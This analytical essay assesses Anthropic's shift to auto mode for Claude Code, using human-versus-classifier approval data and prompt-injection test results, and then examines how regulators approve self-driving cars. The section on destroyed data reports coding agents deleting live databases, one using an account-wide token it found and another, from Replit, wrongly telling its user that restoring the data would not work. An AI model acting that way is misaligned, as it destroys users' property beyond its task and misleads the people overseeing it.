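In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip the checks. It wrote that the change was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. Five months later, it made auto mode the default for both groups. To justify that, it needed evidence that few users reviewed actions carefully.

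### The evidence for the August 2026 default

In its August 7 announcement, Anthropic noted that users approve 97% of permission prompts and took this as a sign that many click without reading. The figure proves little on its own, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all commands when nearly all are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer examines every request and approves 99% of them.

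The main experiment is much better evidence. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells of this table follow from its totals.

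| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have stopped about 16. They mostly noticed dangers that auto mode also flagged, so having an average user review the commands it approves would add very little.

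Testers also became less attentive with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also studied real use. Between May and June 2026, it had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, assessing how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under auto mode.

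Outside firms also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, supplied examples of harmful behaviour that the classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it partly on cases that Anthropic had never seen. Across the seen and unseen cases together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These cases were harsher than ordinary use, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode will miss mistakes in practice.

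Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads could make it act against its user. None of 720 attempts worked on the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. But only 0.09% worked on the Claude models with all permission checks turned off. The test is therefore good evidence that those models are themselves resistant to such attacks, but it provides hardly any evidence of what auto mode adds.

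Besides the estimated 25% rise in pull requests, the announcement cited hours of unattended work as a commercial benefit. Nuro, a self-driving company, leaves research agents running overnight, and its engineers review the finished changes in the morning.

### How far the experiment applies to real work

Anthropic commissioned and published the experiment, and it sells the product. If the test commands resembled the dangers listed in the classifier's rules, the 89% catch rate would overstate how well it catches less familiar mistakes. The classifier missed 17% of real cases in March, somewhat worse than the 11% it missed in the experiment, but there were only 52 real cases and the classifier may have improved between the two measurements.

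The testers also had little to lose, because they worked in an environment set up for the study. A developer whose own customer records are at stake has a stronger reason to read a command. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and real users may go months without seeing a dangerous command. Research on drivers, covered in a later section, suggests that attention drifts when failures are that rare. It isn't clear whether real users would do better or worse than 13.6%.

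Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted most of the argument in a blog post the day after the announcement. He agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but pointed out that auto mode had still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the results on hostile instructions, and preferred to limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a mistake does less harm whatever the classifier decides.

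The experiment compared auto mode with only one form of human review, and Anthropic's data suggest another. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, but only 3% of individual commands. Many of the plan rejections must be about taste or cost rather than danger, but people apparently still read plans. A company could ask people to approve plans and let software check individual commands. Anthropic's announcement includes no test of how many dangerous actions this combination would catch.

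### How much more work would cancel the gain

The expected number of missed dangerous commands is the number the agent attempts times the share the supervisor misses. The testers missed 910 of 1,053 commands, about 7.8 times as many as the 116 that auto mode missed. If these rates hold in real work, switching to auto mode increases total misses only if agents attempt more than about 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as before.

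More output alone wouldn't come close to that. If a team ships 25% more changes and its agents attempt 25% more dangerous commands, misses still fall to about 16% of their former number (1.25/7.8).

The gain from auto mode depends heavily on the supervisor it replaces. In the next table, auto mode's miss rate stays at 11% while the supervisor varies. The last two supervisors are hypothetical.

| Previous supervisor | Dangerous commands caught | Growth in attempts that cancels the gain |
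|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with permission checks off | 0% | 9.1 times |
| A tester after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 8.6 times |
| The average tester | 13.6% | 7.8 times |
| A fairly careful developer | 50% | 4.5 times |
| A very careful developer | 80% | 1.8 times |

A very careful developer who switches to auto mode and then runs two agents instead of one could let through more commands that should have been blocked than before. People who had turned the checks off have the most to gain from auto mode, but the new default may not reach them because Anthropic left existing settings in place. Some users who had set another default did get a one-time suggestion to switch.

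The calculation also assumes that every miss does the same damage. An agent that runs overnight may build on a mistake for hours before anyone looks, and longer runs and work on live systems tend to make misses more harmful. If the average miss became twice as harmful, the gain for the average tester would be cancelled once attempts grew to about 3.9 times their current number. Nobody has published how many dangerous commands agents attempt per week before and after a team adopts auto mode, so whether the gain holds is not settled.

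The data on flagged sessions come closer to measuring real harm, but they have another weakness: Anthropic didn't assign people to modes at random. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a page of the Claude Code manual, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users follow that advice, manual sessions involve riskier work to begin with. Auto mode sessions may be longer, though, and so have more chances to go wrong, which would make their lower rate more impressive.

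The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, there would be 6.3 flagged sessions with serious harm per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. The two modes would look equal if the systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often.

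Auto mode is probably safer than a tired user clicking through prompts, and almost certainly safer than no check at all. The evidence doesn't establish that it is safer than a careful engineer working on a live database. Anthropic accepts this, and its announcement advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those users now have to choose manual approval, which used to be the default.

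### Three cases of destroyed data

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, an online programming service. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it by hand, according to Fortune (2025). Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable". Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring data and developed a planning-only mode for the agent.

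A faster deletion followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes car rental software. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups within nine seconds. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was working on something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token for the whole Railway account on the user's computer and used it to delete the database with a single request. The deletion was immediate because the agent used Railway's programming interface; on the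 website, it would have taken effect only after 48 hours, with a chance to undo it.

Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents the change as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". The company also planned to show more clearly how much access each token gives. Tom's Hardware reported seeing no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

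Railway's remedy, a delay that allows deleted data to be restored, works even if every supervisor misses the danger. A robotaxi company can't reverse a collision, and the delay doesn't help if a coding agent has sent a secret to a public website.

In September 2026 another agent deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes while rebuilding a test environment. It had mistaken links to folders elsewhere for the folders themselves and followed them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the deletion also made the project's version history unrecoverable. Other developers criticised the owner for keeping no remote copy. The article doesn't mention which permission mode was on.

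The agents at PocketOS and in the September case finished within seconds or minutes, so a user supervising them would have had to be watching at the right moment and interrupt at once. At that speed, only a check before the command, or a way to undo it afterwards, gives much protection. These cases can't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble.

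Automatic checks do stop some errors of this size. Anthropic's announcement describes an agent at the company that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode blocked the commands before they ran.

### Who had to agree

No public authority had to approve any of these changes. The United States has no federal licence for coding agents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require permission to change a product's default settings. A bank or hospital may have to follow rules about changes to its own software, but those rules don't apply to the agent's vendor. The OECD can record an incident like the one at PocketOS, but it has no power over the product.

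Customers provided the closest thing to prior approval. Anthropic delayed the new default for large organisations so that their administrators could review it, and it lets them set a different default or turn auto mode off. An administrator can refuse an expansion of unsupervised operation for a whole company, but people outside the company who depend on its systems have no say.

An update on September 25 made auto mode the starting mode on every plan, according to the developer's guide *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026). In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. The company said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the published data applied only to Claude Code.

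In February 2026 Anthropic also advised governments against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. It argued that such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that policymakers should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. Anthropic gains from this advice, since the rule would slow its product down. Its later experiment supports the objection to the rule, because testers who had to approve each command let most of the dangerous ones through. The experiment doesn't show that people can intervene in time once they stop approving commands. A regulator could instead require vendors to report how many dangerous commands their agents attempt and how many get through, or require a delay before any deletion by an agent becomes final.

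## The case for public approval before each widening

Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers share the road with automated cars whether or not they agreed to. People who favour prior approval therefore think a public authority should decide on behalf of these road users before a company removes a supervisor, lets its cars onto new roads or raises the cars' speed limit. They add that the company earns money if the change goes ahead, and that a fault in shared software can reach a whole fleet in one update.

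### Consent, profit and shared faults

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on automated vehicles since the 1990s, discusses consent in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022). Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but pedestrians don't choose to have one driving near them. Koopman also thinks a lower average crash rate is not enough, because it can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers would kill 70 car occupants and 30 pedestrians in a city, and an automated fleet would kill 40 occupants and 45 pedestrians. The fleet would save 15 lives overall but kill 50% more pedestrians. The company selling the rides is badly placed to decide whether pedestrians should accept that added risk.

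Koopman mainly wants companies to follow published safety standards and let independent assessors check that they do, which is less than requiring government approval for every new street. San Francisco wanted more control in 2023, when it opposed the permits for Cruise and Waymo. By August, its fire department had counted 55 times that year that driverless cars got in its way, for instance by driving into an emergency scene. The city had to deal with these disruptions but had no vote on the permits, and its police couldn't write an ordinary traffic ticket to a car without a driver. After the state approved the permits, the city asked it to suspend them and rehear the case.

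In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars cheated on emissions tests. National authorities had approved those cars and missed the cheating for years. The European Union then tightened its approval law with Regulation 2018/858, which lets the European Commission retest cars already on sale and fine their makers. The scandal is a good reason not to take a carmaker's word for what its software does, but it also shows that prior approval can miss cheating.

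### Two permits in California

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California goes to the DMV first. It describes the operational design domain and certifies that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it, that they obey traffic law, and that they can reach a safe stop if something fails. It submits a summary of its tests, a plan for police and firefighters who have to deal with one of the cars, and proof that it could pay $5 million in damages. It also has to declare that it has tested the cars and is satisfied they are safe.

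The DMV can ask for more evidence, refuse the permit or attach conditions. But its rules set no maximum crash rate, so the decision depends on how officials judge the company's own material. In draft rules published in 2025, the DMV also asked for a safety case.

The company then applies to the CPUC with the DMV permit and a plan for protecting passengers. Commissioners vote on a company's first permit to charge for driverless rides, and staff can approve later extensions. To add a city or a faster type of road, the company asks the DMV to amend its permit, submits test evidence for the new conditions, and then writes to the CPUC again. Anyone can protest to the CPUC within 20 days. The DMV, which is responsible for driving safety, has no comparable protest period, so the public can formally object only to the CPUC.

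### UN Regulations 157 and 171

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, and the European Union and Japan both apply it. Governments adopted it in 2020 for speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. In 2022 they agreed to raise the limit to 130 and allow lane changes from January 2023.

A manufacturer applies to a national authority with the system's safety design, an analysis of what could go wrong, and test results. The authority, or a testing body working for it, audits the manufacturer's processes and tests a car on a track and in traffic. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping the car.

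Regulation 157 also says when the car must avoid a crash with a vehicle that cuts in front of it. If the car is closing on that vehicle at v metres per second, it must avoid the crash whenever the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term is the time needed if the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for reaction time. At a closing speed of 40 kilometres per hour (11.1 metres per second), the threshold is about 1.3 seconds, or 14 metres. At 80 kilometres per hour, it is 2.2 seconds, or 49 metres. Doubling the closing speed more than triples the distance at which the car has to recognise the danger, so a good result at low speed is little evidence of how the car would perform under a higher limit.

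Widening under this system takes two decisions. Governments must first amend the regulation. Each manufacturer then asks its authority to extend its car's approval, with new tests if the change affects safety. The second step can be slower. Mercedes-Benz raised Drive Pilot's top speed to 95 kilometres per hour about two years after the UN limit had gone up to 130.

Germany wrote its own ordinance for cars without a driver, which Regulation 157 doesn't cover. The ordinance requires one approval for the vehicle and another for each area where it will operate, according to a text published by the Bundestag. Driver assistance has a separate rule, Regulation 171, which came into force in 2024 and requires the system to check that the driver is paying attention.

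### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Act requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than most comparisons with human drivers, which use an average that includes drunk and distracted ones.

The Secretary of State for Transport authorises a car only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it, in the places and circumstances named in the authorisation. A company of good repute, with enough money to meet its obligations, must accept responsibility for how the car drives. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. To use the car in other places or circumstances, the company must ask the Secretary of State to change the authorisation.

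The Act also creates a permit for passenger services. If a service resembles a taxi, the local taxi-licensing authority must consent, which gives British cities the veto that San Francisco lacked. A company that withholds safety information from the authorities commits a crime, and its managers may be guilty too. That rule is aimed at the kind of nondisclosure that preceded the suspension of Cruise's permit. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to permit some passenger services earlier, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly officials will apply it.

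### China's permits and the Xiaomi crash

China runs a national pilot for Level 3 and 4 cars. A carmaker and the company that will operate the cars apply jointly, with a city's support, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides whether to approve the model after tests and a safety assessment. In December 2025 it approved the first two Level 3 models. One could drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 kilometres per hour on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 on certain expressways in Beijing.

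Since 2021 carmakers have also needed the ministry's approval before they add or change automated driving functions through a software update, including for an extension of this kind. Cities license robotaxi trials themselves and usually issue separate permits as the safety operator moves from the driver's seat to the passenger seat and then out of the car.

Driver assistance faced looser rules until a crash on March 29, 2025. A Xiaomi SU7 was steering itself at 116 kilometres per hour on an expressway in Anhui province when it approached a section closed for repairs. The car warned the driver, who took over only seconds before it hit a concrete barrier, killing three students.

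Less than three weeks later, the ministry called in carmakers and told them to stop advertising driver assistance as autonomous and testing unfinished features on customers. It also restricted how they could release software updates. In September 2025 it proposed a compulsory safety standard for these systems. The ministry responded far faster than American regulators did after the first Autopilot deaths, though it acted before anyone had published a full investigation of the crash.

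### Tesla's application in the Netherlands

Tesla's effort to bring FSD to Europe is the best-documented case of a company asking permission to widen driver assistance. European rules allow hands-free systems of this kind only on motorways, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. FSD also steers in cities, so Tesla applied for an exemption under Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858.

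Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the exemption is for new technology that doesn't meet existing rules but offers an equivalent level of safety. One member state examines the system and can approve it for its own territory. Other states may then recognise that approval, and a committee of all 27 votes on whether to extend it to the whole European Union.

Tesla approached the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, in late 2024. RDW says it tested FSD for more than a year and a half on its track and on public roads. Shortly before the decision, Tesla again gave an expected approval date on its European X account. RDW confirmed that the process was in its final phase but would not commit to a date.

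RDW approved FSD on April 10, 2026. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel as long as they can take over at once. Sensors check whether they are watching the road, and drivers who repeatedly fail to watch it are temporarily locked out of the system. RDW also warned that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If that is right, Tesla's American crash record is weak evidence about the safety of the European version.

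In April RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it had weakened this to "at least as safe". RDW published no data for either claim, Reuters reported, so outsiders can't tell what had changed.

### The emails between Tesla and RDW

On October 7, 2026, Reuters published an investigation based on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and authorities in seven European countries. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint, reports that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive.

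*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in November 2024 a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical for our leadership". The employee said the leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the authority by whether it met that date. Further exchanges in the table come from *Tesla FSD in Europa*, a German summary by Schröder (2026), and from Reuters' August report on secrecy.

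| What Tesla wanted | How RDW responded |
|---|---|
| A breakdown of hours for every RDW employee before it paid a €365,000 bill for five months of work | A week later, an employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW might reduce its effort |
| To submit its own test reports, without an RDW inspector travelling to witness the tests | RDW offered to monitor some of the tests remotely |
| To avoid a meeting about over-the-air software updates | An employee wrote that RDW didn't want to go too deep into technical details and didn't question Tesla's process |
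| To know the planned tests and the names of the safety drivers in advance | RDW agreed |
| An assurance that RDW would "never" release a certain document | RDW replied that manufacturers could always ask for an exemption from disclosure |

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. RDW didn't comment on the emails themselves, but said that it assesses every manufacturer's systems "objectively and independently" and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of the work. Five experts on automated vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and were concerned about RDW's impartiality.

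Some of this is ordinary, since a testing body has to arrange dates and safety drivers with the company whose car it is testing, and a customer may query a large bill. The exchange about software updates is more troubling, because an update can change how an approved car drives, and an authority that doesn't examine the update process has to trust the company to tell it when that happens. Remote monitoring matters less if RDW's own staff repeated the important tests on the road. RDW says it carried out its own tests, but it has blacked out large parts of the emails and kept the test results secret. The emails are good evidence that Tesla pressed for an easier review and got some of what it wanted, but they don't show that RDW approved a system it would otherwise have rejected.

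### From the Dutch approval to the EU vote

Tesla could cite RDW's approval to other governments. By September, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had followed the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. By October eight countries allowed FSD, and by early December about a dozen did, most recently Italy. Claims Journal reported that other authorities relied heavily on the Dutch research, so these approvals were not a dozen independent reviews.

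Other officials were harder to persuade. On April 30 the Swedish Transport Administration advised voting no unless Tesla removed the car's ability to break speed limits, according to a letter found by Mannes and Roy (*Sweden may oppose Tesla's supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*). The Dutch version let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit the car detected. In July France's transport minister refused to approve FSD in that form, citing speeding and weak checks on the driver. Finland's authority thought the system often made safer decisions than a person, but worried about steep, winding roads and about drivers having to correct sudden mistakes.

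Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so with Sweden and one more country they could have blocked approval. That gave them bargaining power the smaller countries lacked.

Musk spoke with Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, on September 9. The public learned of the conversation only when the ministry answered a parliamentary question, according to Hesse (2026), in *Teslas Fahrassistent*. On October 6 the ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading. It said Tesla had offered to use "Tesla Assisted Driving" instead and that the car would go no more than 10% over the speed limit. Lambert reported that Bilger supported approval across the EU on those terms. Tesla had renamed the technology once before, when it introduced "Supervised," according to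 ntv's *Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend* (2026). Tesla kept the old name in the United States.

The lower speed cap does narrow what the system may do. Where the limit is 50 kilometres per hour, the highest setting falls from 75 to 55, and a car needs nearly twice as much distance to brake from 75. The driver's chosen excess also resets to zero each time the car starts, Jakobi reports, and above 130 kilometres per hour the driver has to hold the wheel. But the car can still exceed the limit, and the Swedish agency objected to that. The cap also depends on the car reading the limit correctly, and a Belgian safety group found in September that it often misread signs. A car that mistakes a 30 zone for a 50 zone could still drive at 55.

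The committee was due to consider Tesla's system in late November, but the Commission moved the meeting to December 15 (Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026)). By then the Dutch had submitted a revised list of changes, and the Commission wrote that everyone involved considered further technical changes necessary before approval.

France announced on December 4 that it would vote in favour, after asking Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Musk expected approval in the European Union and China by the end of the month. Tesla began sending the software to some cars in China the same day.

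If the committee votes no, the national approvals, including the Dutch one, lapse after six months. A yes vote might not end Tesla's requests. In April Musk told analysts that Tesla would next seek approval for driverless robotaxis in Europe, according to Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*.

This process fits the argument from consent only loosely. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-free driving in cities based on a single national approval (ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026)). People on the road can't judge whether officials represented them well if they can't see the evidence. Still, European officials obtained a lower speed, stricter driver monitoring and a more accurate name before most Europeans encountered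 the system. In the United States, regulators began investigating FSD on city streets after Tesla had released it.

### How much delay costs

Musk warned that delaying approval in France would lead to more deaths, an argument that supporters of early release also make in the United States. About 20,000 people die on the European Union's roads each year. If FSD did 1% of all driving there, the eight-month delay between the Dutch approval and the December meeting would result in about 13 more deaths if FSD was 10% safer than the drivers it replaced, or about 13 fewer if it was 10% more dangerous.

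Tesla has not shown which of these is closer to the truth. On September 1 it claimed that its cars had 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD than with a person driving. Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined its European research for Reuters found no evidence in it that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Tesla had compared its own professional drivers, using FSD, with ordinary owners driving by hand. The FSD cars had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates, so Tesla instead compared measures such as hard braking, honking and how often drivers signalled.

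Delay also hurts slower companies. A small firm may run out of money while it waits, which would leave the market to companies large enough to keep lawyers and test fleets in several countries.

### Whether authorities know enough to judge

RDW's bill gives a rough idea of how many people examined FSD. It charged €365,000 for five months, or €73,000 a month. At an assumed €125 an hour, that pays for about four people working full-time, on a system that a far larger team at Tesla had spent years building. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, mostly for vehicles and parts that don't learn from data. Four capable people can test whether a car detects an inattentive driver, but they would struggle to find a fault that appears once in a million miles without the company's records.

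Relying on those records is a serious weakness when the company has an interest in the result. With its first letter in November 2024, Tesla sent RDW a link to its American safety statistics. It later gave Swedish officials slides saying FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, a figure calculated as if every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles, were an FSD-equipped Tesla (Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026)). Ten of the eleven researchers Reuters consulted considered Tesla's figures misleading marketing, according to newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026).

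RDW replied that it doesn't rely on marketing claims and had validated, tested and audited the data Tesla collected during the review. It also said Tesla had not given it misleading data (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*). The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*).

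The Norwegian road authority, which had seen the Dutch data, told drivers that the data differ from Tesla's published statistics, which make the cars look safer. This gives RDW some support, since the regulators appear to have had better evidence than the public did. But they keep it confidential as a trade secret, and Oliver Carsten, a professor at the University of Leeds who helped to write European rules on automated driving, sees no reason why RDW's test results couldn't be public. An authority could publish the scenarios it tested, the number of failures and the pass mark without revealing how the software works.

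### Choosing the friendliest authority

Article 39 lets the manufacturer choose which country examines its system first. An authority that charges for this work and is known to be difficult could lose business to another. Volkswagen's critics made a similar complaint about national authorities after the emissions scandal.

Tesla had obtained European approvals through RDW since its early cars, so its choice of the Netherlands is not evidence that it was looking for a lenient authority. But the incentive to choose a lenient authority exists whatever Tesla's motives were, and the vote by the other member states is a good defence only if some of them examine the system themselves. France said in September that it would run its own tests. When Greece announced that it aimed to approve FSD, it cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic", which RDW considers not comparable.

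The European Commission could remove the incentive by assigning each application to an authority, paying that authority from a common fund, and having a second country repeat some of the tests. In the United States, a company can avoid a strict authority by launching in a state that requires no permit. Texas required none when Tesla's robotaxis started there.

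## Whether a person can supervise a system that seldom fails

Releasing a system early under human supervision is safe only if the supervisor catches its failures. The main argument against relying on the supervisor has three premises:

- People who seldom see a failure stop watching closely.
- People who aren't watching closely react late, or not at all.
- Engineers improve a system by making its failures rarer.

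If all three are true, improving the software makes its supervisor worse. But there are also fewer failures to miss, so whether the two together become more dangerous depends on how far the supervisor's attention falls compared with how much the software improves.

### Bainbridge and the research on vigilance

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate, including noticing when the automation goes wrong. Citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

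Mackworth's own results were less stark. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. But the double steps came every few minutes, whereas a driver may go months without seeing a dangerous failure.

Later experiments found that people are less likely to notice a system's failure when it seldom fails, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal Uber crash. Researchers call this automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it has worked well so far.

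Automation also takes away practice, so skills fade. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, but car buyers usually get none. Drivers also have little time to prepare. A driver who looks up from a phone has a second or two, while operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

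### What drivers do when the car steers itself

Researchers from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, lent ten people a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a driver-assistance system, for a month and filmed them driving. By the end, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020).

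In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues applied the same analysis to 29 drivers in three groups. All three ate, groomed themselves or handled electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand. Two groups became more distracted in the second fortnight. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month, even though its cars had updated attention reminders, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). IIHS had recruited the third group from frequent highway drivers, who may have had more reason to trust Pilot Assist because it works best on highways. Each group had at most ten people, so the study can't separate the effects of the drivers, the roads and the software.

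Some of the change in drivers' behaviour is immediate. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, an analysis of 16 Tesla owners on uncongested highways, found that immediately after switching Autopilot on, they drove hands-free 32% more and looked down or at the centre screen more. Fatigue can't explain such a quick change, so these drivers apparently decided that the car needed less of their attention. Warnings can probably influence that decision more easily than they can prevent fatigue.

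Drivers' glances away from the road also get longer. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, MIT researchers analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off. With Autopilot on, 22% of glances at the centre screen lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% with it off, ScienceAlert reported. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 200 feet in two seconds. Looking away for that long doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). That figure is for drivers in general, and driver assistance may brake for some of the hazards a driver misses.

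The evidence that inattention slows people's reactions comes mostly from simulators and test tracks. *When Context Dominates* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that long passive monitoring slows takeovers and raises the risk of a crash when the automation fails. Insurance claims don't show a clear effect. In a study of BMWs and Minis, IIHS linked collision warnings and automatic braking to fewer claims, but found no statistically significant further reduction from adding a system that also steers. The claims data don't include whether that system was on, so the study could have missed either a benefit or a harm.

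Drivers often step in. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and examined in detail 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off. This is limited evidence of alertness, because pressing the brake often switches the system off. In 78.5% of 2,031 cases where the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, the two vehicles came closer to colliding in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before.

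Wang and Zhou's data include takeovers but not the occasions when a driver should have taken over and didn't. The investigation behind the Autopilot recall counted crashes but not the ones drivers prevented. Nobody appears to have published both takeovers and crashes for the same cars, so the share of failures that drivers miss is unknown.

### What driver-monitoring cameras catch

Older driver-assistance systems check for attention by sensing slight turns of the steering wheel. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people who used one such system, Tesla's Autopilot, for a month. The drivers triggered 3,858 reminders in about 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of reminders that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%, but the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%. Drivers also spent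 more time looking away or doing other things around the reminders. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings escalated. About half of the reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor.

A camera pointed at the driver's face can detect a long look at a phone, which a steering sensor can't, so it comes closer to measuring attention. Many drivers seem willing to accept one. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) found that 87% of 3,475 Subaru owners surveyed said they usually drove with theirs on. Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test programme, introduced a protocol in January 2026 that calls for such cameras. Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries* estimates large benefits from the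 technology, but these are projections rather than observed reductions in injuries.

Two crashes in 2024 exposed weaknesses in one of these cameras. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary cars at more than 70 miles an hour and killed three people. Neither driver braked or steered.

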